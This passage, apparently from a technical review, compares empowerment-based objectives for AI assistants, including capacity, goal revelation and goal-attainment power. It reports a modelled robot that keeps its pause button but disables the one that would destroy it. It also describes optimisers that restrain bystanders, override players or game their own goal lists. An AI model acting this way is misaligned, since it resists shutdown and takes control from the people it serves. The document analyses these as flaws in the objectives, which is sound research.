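| Active controls | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the goal |
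|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Four room buttons | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

When the board is active, pressing the button for the desired room does nothing, so the person's path is the same for all four goals and carries no information about which one they have. When the room buttons are active, each goal leads to a different room, and the path carries the full 2 bits.

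Unlike capacity, goal revelation depends on what the person does. Someone stuck in the hall could flip the third switch on the board to signal that they want the third room. An observer who understood the signal would learn the full 2 bits, even though the person would still be stuck in the hall.

### Getting the wrong thing reliably

A second result shows that goal revelation can stay high even when people never get what they want. Suppose a machine with one button for tea and one for coffee delivers the selected drink 90 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. An observer who sees a drink learns which goal the person had, gaining 1 bit, while an observer who sees an empty tray learns nothing. Goal revelation is therefore 0.9 bits.

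Now suppose a technician swaps the wires, but people who want tea keep pressing the tea button. They get coffee 90 per cent of the time and never get tea. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the drink, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits while the success rate falls from 90 per cent to zero.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any number of equally likely goals. Mutual information depends on how distinguishable the outcomes of different goals are, and swapping outcomes between goals doesn't change that. All 24 ways to connect four buttons to four rooms give 2 bits of goal revelation, even though one always takes the person to the right room and nine never do.

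The same indifference is harmless in skill discovery. A robot that walks north for label 1 and south for label 2 loses nothing if the labels are swapped, because they are arbitrary. The indifference is a problem for an assistant because a person's goals have meaning. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would have no reason to prefer the working machine to the miswired one.

The result assumes that the person keeps behaving the same way. Anyone who noticed the swap could press the other button and get the right drink. A swap is therefore less serious the more easily people can learn it.

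### Scrambled keys

In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) had already noticed a form of this problem in keyboards. Scrambling the keys doesn't change the mutual information between keypress and character, as long as people press the keys in the same proportions, because each key still types its own character. A 26-letter keyboard has a capacity of 4.70 bits in any arrangement, but most people would type much worse on the scrambled one.

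They wanted to train interfaces for people who can't easily give feedback, such as users of a prosthetic limb, without knowing what those people are trying to do. Their remedy adds a second term to the score. Writing x for the person's command, s for the state before it and s′ for the state after it, the score is

I(s;x) + I(x;s′|s) = H(x) − H(x|s,s′).

The new term, I(s;x), is high when the person gives a predictable command in each state and different commands in different states. Reddy and colleagues assume that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, because they get confused or try one key after another. This noise lowers I(s;x), which is supposed to make scrambled keys score worse.

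That assumption isn't enough, because noise also raises the other term. Suppose a screen asks for A or B equally often, and there is one key for each. A skilled typist always presses the right key. The key can then be predicted perfectly from the screen, so the new term is 1 bit and the old term is zero, because the keypress adds no information. A confused typist who presses keys at random scores zero on the new term and 1 bit on the old one, so both typists have the same total of 1 bit.

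The total falls only if confusion also makes people use a narrower range of commands or give commands that have no visible effect. The second may happen quite often. In one of their experiments, people using an awkward interface sometimes got the cursor stuck at the edge of the screen, where pushing further changes nothing.

Reddy and colleagues applied the score to recordings from earlier studies in which people typed by eye gaze, controlled a simulated robot arm or played a game. It predicted performance in four of five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. In the game, players had to land a spacecraft, and one assistant often overrode their commands to prevent crashes. When the score compared each command with the next moment, it fell as performance rose. Comparing each command with the end of the episode made the correlation positive, but a designer who doesn't know what people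 want can't easily tell which delay is right.

They then asked 12 people to steer a cursor with a mouse whose directions the program had rotated. The program kept changing the angle to raise the score, and people reached their targets faster than with random rotations. It usually settled on either a normal mouse or a completely inverted one, which swaps every direction for its opposite, just as the technician swapped tea and coffee. People could use the inverted mouse because its rule is simple, and some participants said that rotations near 90 degrees were much harder. Raising the score therefore led the program away from mappings that are hard to learn, but it didn't reliably lead to the expected mapping rather than its opposite.

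### What assistants maximise in place of capacity

Whether the switch-board result applies to an actual assistant depends on what the assistant maximises. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add a bonus for the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment.

They define empowerment as capacity but estimate it in two ways. In a grid world, where an assistant moves heavy blocks for a simulated person, they sample 1,000 paths and take the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. Without noise, this estimates capacity, so the switch-board result applies. With seven switches in the record and three steps, the assistant would count 64 final states for the board and five for the rooms.

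Their grid contained no such board, and the person's goal could be any cell, so counting reachable cells was nearly the same as counting reachable goals. With this method, a person enclosed by four blocks in the middle of the grid reached the goal in every trial. When the assistant instead tried to infer the goal and considered every cell possible, the person succeeded in half the trials, because the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal. Inference worked better when there were only two candidate goals, one of them correct. The person then always reached the goal, in 2.57 steps on average instead of 4.8.

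Du and colleagues needed a faster method for experiments with real people in the same spacecraft game, so they simulated ten random continuations from each state and computed the variance of the craft's final position. The capacity formulas for the board and the rooms don't apply to variance, and the choice between the two can depend on units. Suppose the four rooms lie 10 metres from the hall in four compass directions, and a simulated person acts at random for three steps. The variances of the two position coordinates add up to about 70 if positions are in metres and 0.00007 if they are in kilometres. The variances of seven switches recorded as 0 or 1 add up to about 1.2 whichever unit is used for position. An assistant using this measure would therefore activate the rooms if positions are in metres and the board if they are in kilometres.

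Another weakness of variance is that, unlike capacity, it counts variation the person doesn't control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. It still helped in the game, where 20 participants landed successfully in an average of 33 per cent of attempts with the bonus and 17 per cent without it.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead train the assistant to maximise on-policy mutual information, summed over all steps with later steps counting for less. They estimate it for the person's actions much as EELMA does for a language model's. Because the assistant isn't maximising capacity, the switch-board result doesn't apply directly, and the assistant's choice depends on how people behave when they can't reach their goals.

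Suppose the four rooms are equally common goals, and people press the right room button when it works. If they also press it when it doesn't, the board yields 0 bits and the rooms yield 2, so the assistant makes the right choice. But in their proof, Myers and colleagues model people as noisy decision-makers, who are more likely to choose an action the more reward they expect from it. When the board is active and people care only about the rooms, every action is equally useless, so they would choose among all 12 at random and often flip a switch.

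In an illustrative calculation with a discount of 0.9 per step, the value in their experiments, the board yields about 3.5 bits in total. Each random flip adds only about 0.35 bits, but the flipping never stops. The rooms yield 2 bits once, so the assistant would choose the board. Replacing capacity with on-policy information doesn't remove the problem, and an assistant could even count aimless button-pressing as control.

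Myers and colleagues prove a link between their measure and people's rewards. For long enough horizons, the square root of the measure can't exceed a constant times the average reward, so a high score guarantees a minimum average reward. But the proof assumes that people's wants are spread uniformly over all states. The hall and four rooms, combined with the 128 switch settings, make 640 states. Under this assumption, people care about the switches as much as about the rooms, so the board would be useful. For other distributions of wants, Myers and colleagues say that the objective needs a correction in favour of the states people are more likely to want, which requires some knowledge of their goals.

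Their assistant did well in simulation. They tested it with a partner trained to imitate human players in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

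AvE scored below the random assistant in all three kitchens, so the choice of estimate matters a lot. No real people took part in these tests.

### How far the warning reaches

The switch-board result is about an objective, not a trained system. The robot in the proof chooses between two fixed interfaces, and the example doesn't show how often an assistant would face such a choice. Neither Du and colleagues nor Myers and colleagues report an assistant that gave people irrelevant control instead of helping them reach their goals. But their experiments weren't designed to test for this, so they are weak evidence that it wouldn't happen.

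A failure in the spacecraft game resembles the switch board case. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, which sometimes prevented landing altogether. The player wanted to land, but landing ends the craft's freedom to move. Unlike in the switch board case, the player cares about what is being controlled, but in both cases the assistant preserves options even when that interferes with the goal. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by tuning the weight. They tried values from 0.00001 to 10 in simulation and found that 0.001 produced the most successful landings, a test that requires knowing the player's goal.

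Myers and colleagues warn of the same conflict outside games. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having one. The bystanders who lost control in Yang and colleagues' experiments were harmed differently, because the assistant increased another person's influence at their expense.

Researchers could easily test this directly by adding a panel of lamps to the grid world and letting the assistant either connect the panel or clear a path for the person. An assistant that recorded the lamps would have a reason to connect them, while one that recorded only the person's position would clear the path.

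## Counting attainable goals instead of distinguishable outcomes

A person at the switch board has 9 bits of empowerment but can't get into any of the four rooms. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure that ranks the two interfaces in the opposite order, because it counts the goals a person could reach instead of the outcomes they could produce. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revised the theory and derived the measure from axioms. They intend it for a robot that never tries to find out what people want. The robot needs only a list of goals that a person might have and a model of how the person would pursue each one.

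### From goals to bits

A goal here is a set of states, such as all the states in which the kitchen is clean. The calculation has two steps:

1. For each goal g, work out the capability C(g), which is the probability that the person would reach g if they tried. A discount γ slightly below 1 makes early success count for more, so that reaching the goal after t steps counts as γᵗ.
2. Raise each capability to the power ζ, add up the results and take the logarithm:

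goal-attainment power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty scores log₂ k bits, so the working room buttons score 2 bits. Every capability on the switch board is zero, so its score is log₂ 0, or minus infinity. The miswired drinks machine also scores minus infinity, although it revealed people's goals just as well as the working machine did. The working machine scores 0.70 bits at ζ = 2.

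In the full theory, every state belongs to at least one goal, including the state the person is already in, so at least one capability is 1 and power can't be negative. Heitzig and Potham drop this requirement when they compare their measure with capacity for a single choice. The illustrative calculations below also omit it, along with discounting.

Seven axioms in the 2026 version determine the formula:

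- Power depends only on how capabilities are distributed over the goals, and it rises when any of them rises. Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, and a goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which of them ranks higher. Together, these four conditions imply that power is an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. Each term must therefore be a convex function of capability, meaning that it rises faster and faster.
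- Multiplying every capability by the same factor, as a delay would, doesn't change the ranking of states. Only terms of the form C^ζ satisfy this, and convexity then requires ζ to be greater than 1.
- For two independent situations in which the person wants something from each, the two amounts of power add up. This gives the logarithm.

The formula for capability has weaker support. Six further axioms leave its exact form open, and Heitzig and Potham simply chose the simplest candidate.

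The preference for reliability is the most debatable axiom. In their 2025 example, one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes. The first person's sum is 2 and the second's is 4 × (1/2)^ζ. At ζ = 1, both have 1 bit. At ζ = 2, the first still has 1 bit but the second has 0, which matches the intuition that the first person has more power.

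A less attractive consequence of the axiom is that a robot could raise a person's power by making an outcome more predictable, without giving the person any control over it. Suppose a lamp turns on or stays off at random, the person can't influence it, and both results are possible goals. Capacity is zero whatever the odds. At ζ = 2, power is −1 bit if the odds are even, −0.29 bits if the lamp turns on 90 per cent of the time, and 0 bits if it always turns on. Heitzig and Potham interpret a negative value as a sign that "nature" has the power instead of the person. They favour ζ = 2 because k equally likely outcomes beyond the person's control then score −log₂ k, the negative of the score for full control over k outcomes.

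They also prove an inequality with capacity. For a single choice in which every outcome is a goal and the person always takes the best action, power at ζ = 1 is at least as high as capacity. In the house with the sticking door, the four capabilities are 1, 1, 1 and 1/2, so power is log₂ 3.5, or 1.81 bits, against a capacity of 1.70. For larger ζ, power is at least

max over p(a) of [I(A;S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′|A)],

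which is a capacity with a penalty for unpredictable results. In the house at ζ = 2, this penalised capacity is 1.61 bits and power is 1.70. (That power equals the ordinary capacity here is a coincidence.)

The inequality fails when people make mistakes. Someone who presses the wrong one of two buttons 20 per cent of the time has a power of 0.68 bits at ζ = 1, but the capacity is still 1 bit.

### A chain of bounds

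Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this measure to capacity through goal revelation. If no path satisfies two goals and an observer considers all N goals equally likely, then

B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A→ξ) ≤ capacity,

where B is a floor calculated from goal-attainment power. Being able to attain goals thus guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation. The path can't reveal more about the goal than the person's actions convey, because the goal affects the path only through those actions. The actions in turn can't convey more than the capacity.

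To derive the floor, imagine an observer who sees the path and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal it satisfied. This guess is right at least as often as the average capability, which is at least 2^I/N, where I is the person's power. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a limit on how often a guess fails into a limit on the uncertainty that remains. With c = 2^I/N, the result is

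B = cI + (1 − c) log₂ [(N − 2^I)/(N − 1)],

or zero if power is negative. For the working drinks machine at ζ = 1, the floor is 0.53 bits and the other three quantities are all 0.9. Swapping the wires changes only the floor, which falls to zero.

To see how closely the quantities agree in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, eight actions led to five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, the simulated person always chose the action most likely to reach it, and ζ was 1. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states.

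The same state had the highest capacity and the highest goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and the highest goal revelation and the highest floor in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so this agreement is well above chance, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it to a coin flip. The state with the highest floor also ranked near the top for goal revelation, at the 96th percentile on average. With five goals everywhere, the floor ranks states exactly as power does, so the rank correlation of 0.58 between the floor and capacity is the same for power and capacity.

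Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these random environments favour agreement between capacity and goal revelation. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no irrelevant switches, and no wires are swapped. Agreement still weakened as the environments grew, with the rank correlation falling from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

A second floor also covers goals that overlap, and a company could estimate it from records of how people use a system. It compares P, the share of attempts that reach the intended goal, with q, the share that would reach a randomly chosen goal:

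I(G;ξ) ≥ P log₂ (P/q) + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(1 − q)].

For the working drinks machine, P is 0.9 and q is 0.45, which gives a floor of 0.65 bits. For the miswired machine, P is 0 and the floor is higher, at 0.86 bits, so anyone monitoring this number must also check whether P is above or below q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the number only for monitoring, because training a system on it would corrupt the measure.

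### How long should a menu be?

Capacity always favours more options, so a robot that maximises capacity would make a menu as long as possible. Heitzig and Potham show that their measure favours a limited menu if the person choosing from it sometimes makes mistakes.

In their model, the option the person wants has weight e^β and each of the others has weight 1, and the person chooses in proportion to these weights. A larger β means fewer mistakes. The person gets the wanted option with probability

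C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

and power is log₂ (k × C^ζ). Adding an option adds a goal but makes all the others harder to pick out. The two effects balance at k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about 19 options for β = 3 and ζ = 2.

| Options | Chance of getting the wanted one | Capacity | Power at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 2 bits | 1.60 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 bits | 1.51 bits |
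| 1,000 | 2% | 9.97 bits | −1.36 bits |

Even with the best menu, the person gets the wrong thing 47 per cent of the time, so the menu is still long by everyday standards. That error rate might be acceptable for choosing a song but not a medicine. A higher ζ shortens the best menu, which would have about two options at ζ = 10. At ζ = 1 there is no best length, because power keeps rising towards 4.33 bits as options are added.

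The result also depends on how the robot presents the options. Suppose it sorts 20 options into four categories of five, and the person chooses a category and then an option, with the same model of mistakes at both stages. If the value of each category is the chance of getting the wanted option from it, the person succeeds 67 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent with a single list. Power rises from 2.40 to 3.16 bits. Maximising power would therefore give the robot a reason to organise its menus, which maximising capacity doesn't.

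Allowing for a person's mistakes also gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who gives the wrong one of two orders 10 per cent of the time and makes mistakes at the same rate when confirming. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the person's capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so the robot would ask once. A robot that maximises channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because capacity does not account for these mistakes.

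Some of the predicted behaviour is less desirable. In another of their examples, the robot can enable or disable a button that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most parameter values, it lets the person pause it but disables the destroy button, because losing the robot would permanently reduce what the person can achieve.

### Splitting outcomes

Goal-attainment power avoids the switch board's inflated score because nobody listed the switches as goals. We can see how much the measure depends on that list by adding to the earlier four-room example either dust that randomly takes one of ten forms or a dial that the person can set to any of eight positions.

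| What is recorded | What counts as a goal | Capacity | Power at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | Each room | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Room and dust | Each room | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Room and dust | Each combination of room and dust | 2 bits | −1.32 bits |
| Room and dial | Each room | 5 bits | 2 bits |
| Room and dial | Each combination of room and dial | 5 bits | 5 bits |

When each combination of room and dust is a goal, there are 40 goals, and the person can reach each with probability only 0.1. The sum is 40 × 0.1² = 0.4, and its base-2 logarithm is −1.32. If the rooms remain the goals, the dust makes no difference, because the person reaches the room they want whatever its dust looks like.

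The measure therefore depends on how detailed the list of goals is, rather than how detailed the record is. With the rooms as goals, neither the dust nor the dial affects the measure, which is an improvement on capacity. With fine-grained goals, the dial inflates power as much as it inflates capacity, and the dust, which never affects capacity, lowers power by 3.32 bits. That loss would rank a hall that leads to four dusty rooms below a lift that leads to two clean rooms, which scores 1 bit.

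An optimiser with fine-grained goals would try to eliminate random detail. It would gain 3.32 bits by fixing the dust in one pattern, even if nobody cared about the dust. It might also gain by restraining a neighbour. If the neighbour moved at random among four rooms, and every goal specified which room they were in, locking them in one would add 2 bits to the person's power.

Heitzig and Potham's full objective provides some protection here, because the robot has to consider the neighbour's power as well. It combines the power I of all the people involved into

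−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where a larger ξ gives more weight to those with the least power. At ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing that bit. A wandering dog would have no such protection, because the sum includes only people.

### Ten unreliable levers again

A panel of ten levers that each work 89 per cent of the time has a capacity of 5 bits, compared with 4 bits for a panel of four perfect levers. Counting attainable goals with ζ = 2, and treating every joint setting of a panel as a goal, widens the gap to 6.64 bits against 4, even though this measure prefers reliable outcomes.

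The ten levers have 1,024 joint settings, and the person can achieve each with probability 0.31. Squaring this probability reduces each goal's contribution to 0.097. But the ten-lever panel has 64 times as many goals as the four-lever panel, so its sum is still about six times as large. The four perfect levers have the larger sum only if the exponent ζ is above about 3.6.

Raising ζ that far would also cut the best menu from 19 options to about seven. The problem would remain for larger panels, because for any ζ below about 5.9, enough levers with 89 per cent reliability will score higher than four perfect ones.

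Changing the goals has a greater effect than small changes in ζ. In the table, both panels control the same row of lamps, but the four-lever panel controls only the first four.

| What counts as a goal | Ten levers, each 89% reliable | Four perfect levers |
|---|---|---|
| Every joint setting of a panel's levers | 6.64 bits | 4 bits |
| Each lamp on or off, separately | 3.99 bits | 3 bits |
| Every joint setting of the first four lamps | 2.66 bits | 4 bits |

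The last row gives the sensible answer for someone who needs exactly four lamps set correctly, and the second row gives it for someone who wants partial control of many lamps. Goal-attainment power can distinguish these two cases, which capacity can't, but only if the designer already knows which kind of goal people are likely to have.

The incentive to remove randomness reappears when levers are very unreliable. When every joint setting is a goal and ζ is 2, adding a lever raises power only if the lever responds correctly more than 71 per cent of the time. A lever that responds correctly 60 per cent of the time contributes −0.47 bits, and jamming it in one position raises its contribution to 0. An optimiser would therefore remove a control that works more often than not. Under channel capacity, the same lever contributes only 0.03 bits but is still worth keeping.

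### Choosing the list of goals

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham rejected single states as goals because the resulting list "would not behave well under world model refinements", the problem the dusty rooms illustrate. They proposed broader events instead, chosen so that every path satisfies exactly one goal. They hoped a robot could derive the list from what language models already represent about ordinary human goals, without collecting data about any particular person.

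The 2026 version warns that the level of detail in the robot's model of the world and the choice of possible goals could both lead to "wishful thinking". Heitzig and Potham ask independent researchers to try to break the approach. They also note that some goals come in many more variations than others. If the list of goals had ten kinds of tea and one kind of coffee, for example, a café that serves only tea would score 3.32 bits and one that serves only coffee would score 0 bits.

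An appendix suggests generating the goals automatically instead of choosing them. If no two paths lead to the same state, every state becomes a goal. Otherwise, every possible continuation of the path becomes a goal, whatever its length. Without discounting, this gives 585 attainable goals (9.19 bits) for the switch board with seven switches and three steps, and 28 (4.81 bits) for the room buttons. The robot would again choose the switch board, which is the failure the measure was meant to avoid.

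Another option they mention is to weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and to update the weights as the robot learns more. If the ten teas shared the weight of a single drink, the tea café would lose its advantage. But weights don't solve the problem of random detail. Splitting four equally likely rooms into 40 equally likely combinations of room and dust would lower the weighted measure by 6.64 bits, twice the loss without weights. Weighting would also require the robot to estimate people's goals, which the original proposal was meant to avoid.

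A robot that maintains its own list of goals could also manipulate it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that an agent with a capability-based objective can game the choice of its own goals, and they leave the details to a companion paper. The robot could, for example, add ever finer versions of goals it can already help people reach.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, compares several measures of power while studying how people can lose control to an AI that only gives advice. Oberman sets four conditions for a suitable measure:

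- It shouldn't depend on assumptions about how likely different goals are.
- It should measure the ability to change outcomes, and shouldn't rise just because the available outcomes happen to be good.
- It should give the adviser zero power if its messages have no effect, and the power of a direct agent if the person always complies.
- It should yield a single number for how much less the person can attain than before.

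According to Oberman, empowerment fails the fourth condition. POWER, a measure by Turner and colleagues that averages the best achievable reward over random reward functions, fails the first two. Oberman calls Heitzig and Potham's 2025 measure the closest to the paper's own, but it's doubtful whether their measure meets the first condition. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if all goals are equally likely and C^ζ is the chance of success for each goal, the sum over goals equals the number of goals times the average chance of success. Choosing a list of goals therefore has the same effect as making an assumption about their likelihood.

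Oberman's own approach starts by comparing states without such a list. One state gives a person at least as much power as another if the person can do at least as well there by every possible standard. Measures consistent with this ranking can differ only on states it leaves unranked. Goal-attainment power can violate the ranking when people make mistakes. For example, a menu of 100 options scores lower than a menu of 19, even though it includes all 19.

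The order does not rank many of the difficult pairs, such as the switch board and the room buttons, or the ten unreliable levers and the four perfect ones, because each option in a pair is better for some goals. Any measure that does rank them has to include a view of which goals matter, whether the designer states that view or builds it into the record.
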